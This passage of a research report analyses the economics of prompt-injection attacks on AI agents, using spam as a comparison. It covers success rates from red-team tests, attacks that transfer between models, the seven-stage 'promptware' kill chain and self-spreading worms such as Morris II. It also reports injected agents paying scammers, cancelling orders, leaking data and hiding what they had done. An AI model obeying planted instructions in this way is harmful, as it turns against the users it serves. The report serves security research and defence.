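Most of these tests favour the attacker by removing obstacles it could face in practice. Damianakis and Psounis gave their system the user's exact request, which a real attacker rarely knows, and tested the models without any outside defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also switched off the safety classifiers that Google can run alongside its Gemini models. But the tests can underrate the attacker too, because an automatic search can miss attacks that would have worked. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result in which a general search found working attacks in 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries, while a search restricted to one family of techniques found them in 64%.

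### What the attacker gets from practice

An attacker can buy hundreds of tries against a private copy of an agent, but usually gets only one against each victim. The success rates for repeated tries are therefore more useful for estimating F than a. They measure how likely the attacker is to find an attack that works, while a depends on how reliably that attack then works on strangers' agents, which are doing different tasks.

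Hou and colleagues let an attack system practise on one set of goals, then gave it a single try, without feedback, at goals it had not seen. The agent ran real tools, and an attack counted as a success only if the records showed that the agent had carried out the action. The attack worked 82.5% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 49.2% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini. Both are small, cheap models, there were only 60 test cases, and the attacker knew the user's request. Even so, practice clearly helps with the first try. Wang and colleagues found the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their system's first tries worked in 28.6% of scenarios, while people's first tries worked about 1% of the time in an earlier public contest that used the same benchmark.

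The system that succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 mostly failed against the larger Claude Opus 4.5. It broke only one of 21 scenarios in ten tries on one benchmark, and one of 30 on the other.

### Obeying and paying

A test may count an attack as successful when the agent repeats a false statement. Such an attack could help a company that wants a flattering review, but a thief needs the agent to take an action. *BrowseSafe++* separates attacks that only change the agent's answer from those that change something in an application, such as a setting or an order.

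| Model | Changed the answer | Changed the application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 83.5% |

The drop is proportionally largest for Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the four. Storm's visitors were also far more willing to run a free program than to buy pills. An attack that changes an application still hasn't completed a payment, which may also require a saved card, a high enough spending limit and the bank's approval. In Zscaler's sandbox, where success meant making a payment, 4 of 26 models paid the $3.

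The low value for a is 0.04%. This is the 0.2% for one try against Opus 5, cut to a fifth because Sonnet 5 changed an application about a fifth as often as it changed an answer. The high value is 50%, close to what Hou and colleagues found for GPT-5.4-mini. The middle value of 1% is a judgement, based on roughly what an unadapted attack would achieve against an ordinary 2026 model if a third of the successes led to a useful action. The rate should be higher for an attacker who practises and lower for one who doesn't know the user's request.

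### What a success is worth

The attacks that security companies have found on live websites sought payments ranging from $3 for a software licence to a $5,000 transfer, but there is no record that anyone paid. Even a successful attack doesn't always produce a sum to record. Chen and colleagues describe a real incident in which an attacker opened a GitHub issue with a specially written title, and a coding agent that read it ran the attacker's code. The attacker gained access to a computer, which is worth something only to someone who can use or sell that access.

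*Fake News, Real Crashes* estimates that an attacker could make a profit of about $10 per trading agent. The estimate starts from how far one agent's forced order would move the price of a thinly traded stock, which would cost the agent $5 to $20. The six companies in the paper's simulation are larger than a typical company with thinly traded stock, so their prices would move less. To collect the $10, the attacker must also trade ahead of the agent, which takes money and a brokerage account, and the attacker in the paper's threat model has neither.

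Most of the successes in that experiment also came from false news, which gives the agent a false fact but no instruction. False news changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while prompt injection changed only 14%. At a 14% success rate, an attacker would have to reach about 700 agents to earn $1,000 (this report's calculation).

The victims' gains or losses did not show how much the attacker earned. A continuing campaign that pushed agents into buying left them $1,309 better off on average than if they had been left alone, because the market happened to rise. Attacks that raise an agent's running costs, by contrast, take money from the victim without passing it to the attacker. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes injections that keep an agent working until its owner has run up a bill of as much as $3.40 in one session, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a normal one. That money goes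 to the company that runs the model, so the attacker earns nothing unless a rival pays for the damage or the victim pays to make it stop.

Refunds would bring the attacker money more directly. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, wrote 100 messages in which a customer tries to talk a customer-service model into a refund or another concession that company policy forbids. Two of the five models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time when the model represented an airline, about 28% when it represented a hotel, and only about 2% when it represented a second-hand marketplace. Success rates by model ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2.

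These are direct injections, typed by the customer, and the models had no tools, so they never issued a refund. The rates may not apply to planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted typed attacks well but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Zhang gives no sums of money either. A dishonest customer can keep the whole refund but must first buy something, usually under a name the company can trace.

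### Turning access into money

Spammers could leave card payments and shipping to an affiliate programme. An injection attacker who steals a password, a customer list or control of a computer has to find a buyer or commit a second crime with it. The payoff is then roughly

V = amount taken × chance of keeping it × share left after paying helpers

A bank may reverse a transfer once the victim complains. The attacker may also have to share the money with helpers, who might include someone who lends a bank account or a dealer who buys stolen data in bulk. Suppose an agent sends $5,000 to the attacker's account, the bank reverses half of such transfers, and helpers take 60% of the rest. The attacker's average payoff is then $1,000. The 60% is a guess based on the pharmacies, whose affiliates kept about 40% of the income from successful orders.

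Dealers may pay very little for access. On Spamdot.biz, an infected computer sold for 1 to 13 cents, though cleaning it surely cost its owner far more. Access to a company's source code or payment system should sell for much more, but only to a buyer who knows how to exploit it, and finding such a buyer takes time and risks arrest.

The low value for V is therefore 1 cent, the wholesale price of a computer in Asia. The middle value is $3, the price of the fake software licence, and the high value is $1,000, from the example above. None of the three is a measured payoff from an injection attack.

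### How many agents must read it

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an attack, F | $20 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Making and placing one attempt, c | $0.0000033 | $0.01 | $10 |
| Conversion rate per exposure, a | 0.04% | 1% | 50% |
| Payoff, V | $0.01 | $3 | $1,000 |

The expected income from one exposure is a times V, which is 3 cents with the middle values. The low values give $4 per million exposures, almost exactly what Storm's pharmacy spam earned its sender per million emails. The high values give $500 per exposure, but they are unlikely to occur together, since an agent that can send $5,000 is probably better protected than one running on a small, cheap model.

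At 3 cents per exposure, the attacker covers the cost of placing an attempt when e is at least c divided by 3 cents.

| Way of placing the attempt | Cost | Exposures needed to cover it (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| Email from a rented botnet | $3.33 per million | 1 per 9,000 emails |
| Email at the highest volume price | $500 per million | 1 per 60 emails |
| Post from a throwaway account | $0.01 | 1 per 3 posts |
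| Own website | $10 | about 330 per site |

An attacker who asks for $3 also needs about 33,000 exposures to recover the middle value of F, and most of those exposures are needed to cover wages. If F were $20, fewer than 700 would be enough.

Ordinary spam filters could make the cheapest of these attacks unprofitable. In 2008 Gmail let about one in 15,000 of Storm's pharmacy emails into the inbox. If no larger share of injections sent from a rented botnet reached inboxes, the attack would lose money at the middle values even if every recipient had an agent reading the inbox. Mail providers can easily recognise copies of one message sent to strangers. A single plausible email to a company's support address is much harder to catch, and it costs so little to send that c hardly matters.

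### The least certain number

The payoff, *V*, is the least known term, because every estimate of it rests on an asking price, a simulation or the price of something else. The estimates for *c* cover a wider range, but most of that range comes from the attacker's choice of channel, and some prices, such as that of a domain name, are easy to look up. Testers can measure *a* on each new model, although they disagree about how to do it.

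Cryptocurrency payments would be the easiest part of attackers' income to measure first, because anyone can see what a wallet receives. Researchers who scan the web for injections could collect the wallet addresses in them and add up the payments that exactly match the amounts the attackers asked for. Other payments should be left out because, as with the fake licence, a scammer's wallet can receive money from elsewhere. The total would miss card payments, bank transfers and sales of stolen data.

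Banks and card companies could cover some of those by recording whether an agent made a disputed payment and what it had read beforehand. They would also have to record how much money they recovered, since a victim's loss equals the attacker's gain only if the attacker keeps the money. For stolen data and access, the best source would be a dealer's leaked financial records, like the ledgers of the pharmacy programmes.

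## Correcting for the ways agents differ from inboxes

At the middle values, an attacker earns an average of 3 cents each time an agent reads an injection. This figure is based on the assumption that each exposure, like a spam email, has its own small chance of success. Agents differ from people in ways that could make 3 cents far too low, and in a few that could make forecasts based on it too high.

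### Agents that fail together

Storm's pharmacy emails made one sale per 12.4 million attempts, and each recipient decided separately whether to buy. To find out whether one advertisement sold twice as well as another, the spammer would have had to send hundreds of millions of copies of each. Spammers therefore had no cheap way to test how readers would respond to an email, though they could test it against a filter, because one filter protects many inboxes.

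An attacker can test injections on a private agent that runs on the same model as the victims' agents. Suppose that 100,000 agents on one model each read an injection once, that injections succeed 1% of the time on average, and that each success pays $3. If the agents decided separately, as people do, every injection would work on 1% of them and earn $3,000. If they fail together, perhaps one injection in 50 works on half of the agents and the others never work. An untested injection still earns $3,000 on average, but an attacker who tests first can find one that works and earn $150,000 by sending it (calculated here from the assumed figures).

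| | Agents decide separately | Agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Untested injection | about 1,000 successes, $3,000 | usually nothing, but 50,000 successes one time in 50; $3,000 on average |
| Injection that passed a test | about 1,000 successes, $3,000 | about 50,000 successes, $150,000 |

In either case, an attacker would need about 100 tries to see one success. That success is luck if agents decide separately, but if they fail together, it identifies an injection that works on half of them. At $1 a try, more than Wang and colleagues spent, $100 of testing would then multiply the attacker's income by fifty.

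Real agents are somewhere in between. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers repeated a selection of the successful attacks on the models they had beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, and results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar. On Opus 4.5, an attack that had worked once was therefore at least 100 times as likely to succeed as an average attempt, compared with about six times as likely on Gemini 2.5 Pro (calculated here). This suggests that testing an attack beforehand improves its odds most against the models that are hardest to fool.

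These ratios overstate the likely success of an attacker who doesn't know what the victim's agent is doing, because the repeats used the same task and conversation. But some attacks also work on other tasks. The contest's most reusable template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording.

Attacks also transfer between models, though unevenly. The 44 attacks in the selection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attacker who wants wide reach should therefore test on the most resistant model available, even though finding an attack there costs more.

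*CounterSteer* (2026) found a similar pattern when it replayed old attacks on two unrelated open-weight models. Sixty-two attacks succeeded on both models, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Nearly all the successful attacks imitated the format of a conversation or a tool call to make the planted text seem to come from the user or the system. Attacks disguised to get past detectors worked only about 0.4% of the time.

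The developer's instructions also affected how often attacks worked. With two short warnings in the agent's prompts, 7% of the replayed attacks worked, compared with 25% when the researchers removed both. Either warning alone kept the rate close to 7%. Two agents on the same model can therefore fail at quite different rates, and an attacker's private copy of an agent may not match the victim's.

Attackers can practise on an imperfect copy of an agent and still succeed against the real one. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack model that practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office and then attacked the real one. It got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red is not available to outsiders, and OpenAI trained it with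 far more computing power than most criminals could afford.

### One repair for every copy

When agents share a weakness, the vendor can also fix it for everyone at once by repairing the model, whereas nobody could have retrained hundreds of millions of spam recipients. In one class of direct injection, the attacker adds fake model reasoning that presents the decision to comply as already made. These attacks worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

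The value of a tested attack therefore depends on how many agents read it before the vendor fixes the flaw. If an attack cost $1,000 to find, works half the time and earns $3 per success, the attacker needs 667 exposures to recover the cost. An untested attack that works 1% of the time would need about 33,000 to recover the same cost. At 100 exposures a day, the tested attack breaks even in a week and the untested one in 11 months (calculated here). A vendor who takes a month to respond will usually be too late to stop the tested attack from making a profit.

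Repairs also make finding attacks a recurring cost instead of a one-time cost, but they are unlikely to use up the supply of attacks. In the contest, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, and the $40,000 prize pool came to about $4.60 per successful attack (calculated here). Many participants presumably also worked for fun, so a criminal would probably have to pay more.

### No attention to win

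A person has to notice a spam email, open it, follow the link and pay, whereas an unattended agent reads whatever its software gives it. In the Storm data, somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 people who saw the advertisement might have visited the site, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy, which gives one attempted purchase for every 376,000 to 37.6 million emails seen. At the middle conversion rate of 1%, an agent is about 4,000 to 400,000 times as likely to do what the attacker wants as a person who sees a spam email (calculated here).

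Income rises by less because the assumed payoff is only $3, compared with about $50 for a pharmacy sale. Per message read, the attacker earns roughly 230 to 23,000 times as much as the spammer did (calculated here). This is the largest correction, but it applies only when an agent reads the message and can take the requested action. An agent without a payment tool can't buy anything, unlike a person who wants pills and can find a credit card.

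Spam's returns also fall as people get used to ignoring it, whereas an agent with no memory of the last message may respond to the next. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) let an attacking agent try up to three times to infect another. The success rate rose from 54% after one try to 78% after up to three for agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 48% to 56% for GLM-5. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have reached about 90% and 86% (calculated here). Repetition therefore helps the attacker, but some agents keep refusing.

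Agents also act on email faster than people do, which mostly helps the attacker. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam campaign ran for weeks, which gave filter operators plenty of time to react. If a triage agent reads each email within a minute of its arrival, every copy in a large mailing could take effect before the first victim complains.

Prompt injections may also draw fewer complaints than spam. Mail providers learn from users who report spam, but the user of an unattended agent may never see the injection. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done. About 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions and 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's met all the conditions for a successful attack. The others often left a clue in the agent's reply, which helps only if someone reads the reply.

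### Pages that agents have to find

One planted page can affect every user whose agent retrieves it, as Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. The number of exposures is roughly

exposures per page = relevant searches per day × share of searches in which an agent opens the page × days online

Suppose that agents search for a topic 1,000 times a day, that 2% of those searches lead an agent to the attacker's page, and that the page stays up for 30 days. The page gets 600 exposures, worth $18 at 3 cents each, which covers the $10 cost of a website. If the share falls to 0.5%, the page gets 150 exposures, worth $4.50, and the attacker loses money. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has published the real ones.

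Web spam is a closer comparison than email here, because the attacker has to compete for a place in the search results and most pages get hardly any visits. But visits also depend on how agents use those results. An agent that opens 20 results for each question will reach pages that a person who opens two would never see. A change to the agent's software, such as using fewer results or preferring well-known sites, could therefore cut the attacker's income even if search rankings stayed the same.

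Some attacks keep working after an agent reads them once. In 2024 a researcher showed that a web page could add instructions to ChatGPT's long-term memory, which then affected the user's later conversations. Brodt and colleagues distinguish this from an injection in an email archive or shared document, which takes effect again only when someone's request happens to retrieve it. Because one visit could affect many conversations through stored memory, a count of page visits would understate the attack's reach.

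A search company can remove a page containing a prompt injection from its results, which ends most of the page's exposures at once, whereas a spam filter has to catch each email separately. But the company first has to find the page, and an attacker can post the same text elsewhere for about a cent.

### Attacks that pass themselves on

Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. They divide an attack into seven stages: getting the text into the model's input, overcoming its safety training, finding out what the application can do, persisting into later sessions, receiving new instructions, spreading, and doing the final damage. An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 incidents and studies in the paper includes all seven.

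None of the three cases from 2023 involved spreading, compared with three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The authors chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so the increase mainly shows what researchers have learned to do. "Spreading" also includes moving from one program to another on the same device. By this report's count from the paper's table, only four of the 11 spreading cases involve an attack that copies itself to other agents or projects.

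The best-known of these is Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024 for AI email assistants. It works like this:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions to copy the text and include private information.
2. The recipient's assistant stores the email in an archive that it searches when it drafts replies.
3. The user asks for a draft, and the assistant happens to retrieve the attacker's email.
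4. The model follows the instructions, so the draft contains both the worm and some of the user's private data.
5. The user sends the draft, and the next person's assistant stores it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, an August 2026 review, describes the test, which used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The review stresses that the experiment showed the attack was feasible, but was not an outbreak on a public email system. In a shorter article for Lawfare, also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe the worm's spread as "sublinear", meaning that it slowed over time.

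To add self-spreading to the accounts, let R be the average number of further agents that each infected agent infects. If R is below 1, each initial infection leads to a total of

total infections = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

so an R of 0.5 doubles the number and an R of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Above 1, the infection grows until it runs out of targets or someone stops it.

R depends heavily on how many people have a vulnerable assistant. Suppose an infected assistant writes 20 infected emails before someone cleans it up, and one in five of those that reach a vulnerable assistant infects it. R is then four times the share of recipients with such an assistant. At a share of 10%, each initial infection leads to a total of 1.7 infections, including itself. At 20% the total is five, and above 25% the number of infections keeps growing (calculated here). A worm that fails this year could therefore succeed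 next year with the same text if more people have vulnerable assistants by then.

### What the laboratory worms have shown

More recent worms need less help from users. In an isolated network, Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. The worm wrote itself into the agent's settings, ran whenever the agent restarted, and passed itself on in group chats. It completed all three steps in 63% of 2,250 trials, and its success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. It spread through chains of up to five agents, the longest the researchers tested.

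They estimate that each infected agent would infect 2.0 to 4.2 others in every round of contacts. They got this range by multiplying the success rates by five, because they assumed that each agent meets five others. They didn't measure how often real OpenClaw agents meet. None of the five models was from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The worm also became less effective when agents had to write out its text themselves, because the wording grew vaguer with each copy. Versions that passed on a link or a software package didn't have this problem.

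*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes another laboratory worm, which spreads between agent platforms through saved files without human action. OpenAI found self-copying injections in June 2026 while using GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and published the result in September. In the simplest example, an email from a personal trainer's assistant got the user's agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email, instructions included. Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the published examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had seen no sign of such attacks outside its training environments.

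*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) reports more reassuring results. It tested whether agents would persuade one another to adopt and spread an idea. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and an ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. The paper concludes that the risk is real but currently limited. But its agents spread ideas through open persuasion, so the results may not apply to hidden instructions disguised as routine office procedure.

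### Is a worm likely?

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler argues that one of the first big AI attacks could be a worm. He expects openly available models to match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by early 2027. He suggests that attackers may already be collecting email addresses and web forms that feed into AI systems, and waiting until most people have an agent reading their messages. They would then release several new injections at once, each able to steal data and send itself to the victim's contacts.

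An attacker has reason to wait before releasing a worm, because its growth depends so much on how many recipients have vulnerable agents. Releasing it too early would also give vendors a chance to repair their models. The best attacks in the contest worked on every model, which makes this plan more plausible. Strong open models would help an attacker search for injections without using a vendor's service, where someone might notice.

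The argument assumes that many agents can send messages without approval and that the injection survives as it passes between different products. OpenClaw agents can already send messages without approval by default, but injections are only known to have spread between different agent platforms in laboratory tests. Mail providers can also look for self-copying text, because an outgoing message will resemble one that the same agent has just read.

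*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) compares agent worms with older ones such as Slammer, which infected most of the vulnerable computers within about ten minutes in 2003. It argues that no patch can remove the weakness, because agents are useful only if they follow instructions. But defenders don't have to remove it completely, because a worm dies out if R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, stays below 1. If each infected agent contacts five others, as Zhang and colleagues assumed, and is cleaned up after one round of contacts, a success rate below 20% would be enough.

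A worm also isn't an obvious way to make money. Miessler points out that a huge, sudden leak would lead everyone to change their passwords, while an attacker who used stolen ones quietly could go unnoticed for much longer. A profit-seeking attacker would therefore want to limit the spread, but a vandal or a government might not. Storm's postcard emails similarly recruited machines that could send more spam, but each new infection needed a person to run a program.

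An outbreak on one platform seems more likely in the near future than a worm that reaches everyone's email. OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what an agent can access on its computer, stopped the laboratory worm completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the sandbox switched on.

### Injections that aren't attacks for profit

Site owners place most of today's web injections, usually to repel or steer AI visitors, and email spam has no close parallel to this. Only about one in eight of the injected pages in Common Crawl clearly offered a profit, so a forecast that counted every injected page as a for-profit attack could start about eight times too high.

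Injections by site owners may also increase if owners come to dislike scrapers more. They would probably continue even if every agent ignored them, since adding a line to a site's layout takes almost no effort. A practical solution is to sort injections by purpose before measuring a trend.

### Where the comparison holds

The corrections below can't all be multiplied together. For example, the increase for attention already assumes a 1% conversion rate, so testing can raise that rate by at most another hundredfold.

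| Difference | Effect on the spam-based estimate | Size (calculated here) | Defenders' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fail together | Raises the conversion rate for a tested attack | About 6 to 100 times in the contest | One repair protects every copy |
| Agents need no persuading to read | Raises the conversion rate per message read | About 4,000 to 400,000 times | Limit what the agent can do |
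| Agents have to find a planted page | Raises or lowers exposures | From none to thousands per page | Remove the page from search results |
| An attack can copy itself | Raises exposures | Double if R is 0.5, tenfold if R is 0.9, no fixed limit above 1 | Keep R below 1 |
| Site owners place most web injections | Lowers the count of attacks for profit | Divide by about 8 | Sort injections by aim |

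The comparison with spam holds well for the attacker's costs and revenue, including the break-even test and the reasons for sending cheap attempts in bulk. It also holds for email delivery, because an emailed injection has to get past the same filters as spam. For injections planted on web pages, web spam is a good guide to the competition for search rankings, but not to what agents do with the results.

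The comparison with spam holds only weakly for evasion and recovery. Spammers also tested their messages and adapted to shutdowns, but an injection attacker can test the agent as well as the filter, and a vendor can retrain the agent. Attackers' income could therefore jump when someone finds a weakness that many agents share, then collapse after it is fixed, and so be less steady than the sales that the pharmacy programmes recorded.

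Spam's conversion rates don't apply to prompt injection, and spam's history can't be used to predict when a worm might start to grow by itself. It also doesn't help forecast the injections that site owners put on their own pages, since most of those owners aren't trying to make money from the agents that read the pages.

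## Forecasting volume and sophistication

An attacker earns nothing from an injection until an agent reads it, so the forecast starts with how much outside material agents read. The best public figures are for Muse, Meta's personal agent, which browses the web, sends email and books travel for its owner. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that people in the US and Canada set up more than 10 million Muse agents in the six weeks after the September 2026 launch.

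Only a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it daily, or about 2.5 million people. A few weeks after the launch, more than 4 million people used it in some way each week, but only about 3 million gave it a prompt, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, keep working after the user closes the app. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI made them available on ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they previously required a plan starting at $100. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that Dots are available on its business plans and are on by default for large companies.

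Business and coding agents have no public count like Meta's, so most of the estimate below is assumption. An "unattended reading" occurs when an agent reads one outside item, such as an email or a web page, and could then take a consequential action without asking anyone.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents active on a given day | 3 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Outside items each agent reads a day | 20 | 50 | 200 |
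| Share of readings that are unattended | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Unattended readings a day (calculated here) | 3 million | 100 million | 3 billion |

The low estimate for the number of agents is only slightly higher than Muse's number of daily users. The middle estimate also accounts for Dots, business and coding agents, and other countries.

In Common Crawl, about one page in a million carried an injection that clearly offered someone a profit. If agents encounter such injections at the same rate, the middle estimate is 100 exposures a day worldwide. The real number could be many times higher, because phrase searches miss disguised injections and nobody has counted the ones in email.

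### The reference case

The rest of the forecast uses one illustrative attack, called the reference case. It succeeds in 0.1% of unattended exposures, each success pays the attacker $50, and each exposure costs $0.001. The attacker therefore expects $0.05 in revenue per exposure and would break even at one success in 50,000 exposures.

These inputs are illustrative, but all three fall within the ranges estimated earlier. The success rate is between the rates for the most resistant models and the 1% assumed for an ordinary model. The payoff matches what a spammer earned from a pharmacy sale. An exposure costs $0.001 if ten agents read a post that costs a cent to place.

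An injection attacker needs 1,000 exposures on average for one success, at a cost of $1, so any payoff above $1 makes a profit. Spammers needed much more from each sale. Storm's spammers sent 12.4 million emails per sale, so at $33 per million, the higher of the two wholesale prices in Rao and Reiley's paper, a sale had to bring in about $410 to break even. The $33 figure may contain a misplaced decimal point. At Cutwail's rental price of $3.33 per million, the break-even amount is $41 (calculated here).

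The reference case leaves out the fixed cost of finding an attack that works. If that cost is $1,000, the attacker needs about 20,400 exposures to recover it. At 100 exposures a day, that would take nearly seven months, even if one attacker were responsible for all of them (calculated here).

### Why attacks are still rare

A fiftyfold return should attract many imitators. Since there is little sign of them, one or more of the inputs is probably too favorable to attackers, or something outside the reference case is holding them back.

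The market may still be too small. At 100 exposures a day, attackers worldwide would succeed once every ten days and share $5 a day, or about $1,800 a year (calculated here). Attackers could plant more injections, but a beginner would struggle to tell whether the attack worked. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calculates that an attacker with a one-in-1,000 chance of success has about a 60% chance of seeing no victim in the first 500 tries. An attacker who sees none can't tell whether the plan is bad or they were unlucky. At ten exposures a day, 500 tries would take 50 days.

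Real payoffs may also be much lower than $50. The fake Python licence that Zscaler found was priced at $3, which would cut the return in the reference case from fifty times the attacker's cost to three times. The page also asked human developers to pay, so the scammer wasn't relying on agents alone. The models that paid in Zscaler's sandbox were two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

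Many agents can't do what a thief wants. Subscribers in the US have to approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called Wallet, so an attacker would have to fool the person as well as the agent. But *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. This gives a hijacked Dot other ways to cause harm.

The attacker also has to turn a successful attack into money. Herley writes that "few programs output cash", and counts a theft of bank passwords as a failure if the thief can't then make an irreversible transfer.

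Together, these problems could remove most of the profit. Suppose only one unattended agent in five can pay or hand over anything worth selling. Suppose also that the attacker keeps only $10 of the $50 the agent sends, after reversed payments and helpers' fees. The return then falls from fifty times the cost to twice the cost, and recovering a fixed cost of $1,000 takes a million exposures (calculated here).

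Prompt injection competes with easier crimes for the same criminals. Someone who already runs phishing campaigns has the tools and the buyers, and may see no reason to learn a new kind of attack. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found more advertisements for AI specialists on criminal forums in 2026, but only a limited number of criminals who had added generative AI to their tools.

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives a more general reason to expect few attacks. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally be able to get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. A mass attack has to be profitable on average, so showing that an attack works on one victim is weak evidence that criminals will adopt it.

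The explanations lead to different forecasts. If attacks are rare because few agents have powers useful to attackers, attacks should increase quickly as companies let agents spend money without approval. If the main obstacle is cashing out, attacks should increase slowly, because banks and payment companies won't change much as agents change. Low payoffs and a shortage of useful targets seem the most likely causes at present, since the one well-documented payment scam was for only $3 and the newest mass-market agent requests approval before it buys.

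### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of victims. A mass attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing, where sending 10 million emails costs little more than sending 5 million. A targeted attack takes work for every victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

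Herley compares the two using Storm's pharmacy campaign, which sent about 350 million emails and took about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it cost $2,800. An attacker who spent the same amount on an hour's work per victim, at the minimum wage, could reach only 386 people. To earn as much as the mass attacker, the targeted attacker needs

(ratio of success rates) × (ratio of payoffs) ≥ ratio of people reached

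where each ratio divides one attacker's figure by the other's so that the advantage comes out above 1. Here the ratio of people reached is about 900,000.

A targeted attacker has to find victims worth far more than average, because better emails alone would not produce enough sales. People clicked on 24.2% of the hand-personalised emails in Czybik and colleagues' experiment, and one in 376 visitors to the copied pharmacy site in the Storm study tried to buy. At those rates, 386 emails would produce about a quarter of a sale (calculated here). Herley says finding such victims requires wealth to be concentrated in a few people whom the attacker can identify from outside.

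Companies' agents probably meet the first condition, because a few can move large sums and most can't. They often fail the second, because a stranger can't easily see which tools an agent has. Public software projects are an exception, because their settings may show which agent reads bug reports and what it can do. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. If outsiders can recognise those addresses, attackers will know which messages an agent will read.

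### How automation moves the line

Tailoring an attack to its target is worthwhile when

increase in success rate × payoff > extra cost per attempt

Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing and 72% for a targeted version, a 4.5-fold increase. For Storm's spammers, even an improvement of that size would have been worthwhile only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email. Automatic personalisation cost 3 cents per email in Czybik and colleagues' study, 1,500 times that limit.

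The attacker can spend much more on tailoring in the reference case. If tailoring raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.45%, each exposure brings in another 17.5 cents on average, so the attacker can spend up to that much on tailoring it. An hour's work at $7.25 would still need a payoff above about $2,070 per successful attack to break even, but automatic tailoring at 3 cents would need only about $8.60 (all calculated here).

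This roughly predicts that attackers asking for less than about $9 will copy cheap templates, those asking for up to about $2,000 will use automatic tailoring, and only those asking for more will tailor by hand. These thresholds would change if tailoring worked better or worse on agents than on people. For instance, if an hour's work raised the success rate to 10%, it would be worthwhile for any payoff above $73.

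The $3 licence scam fits the prediction. Its ten linked repositories offered tools for tasks as different as restaurant bookings, visa applications and trainer releases, which suggests that the scammer changed the subject and reused the method. Templated attacks should remain the great majority of attempts, perhaps more than 95%, but tailored attacks should cause most of the losses. In email, Barracuda estimates that spear phishing makes up less than 0.1% of all messages but accounts for 66% of data breaches.

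### Why some attacks will stay crude

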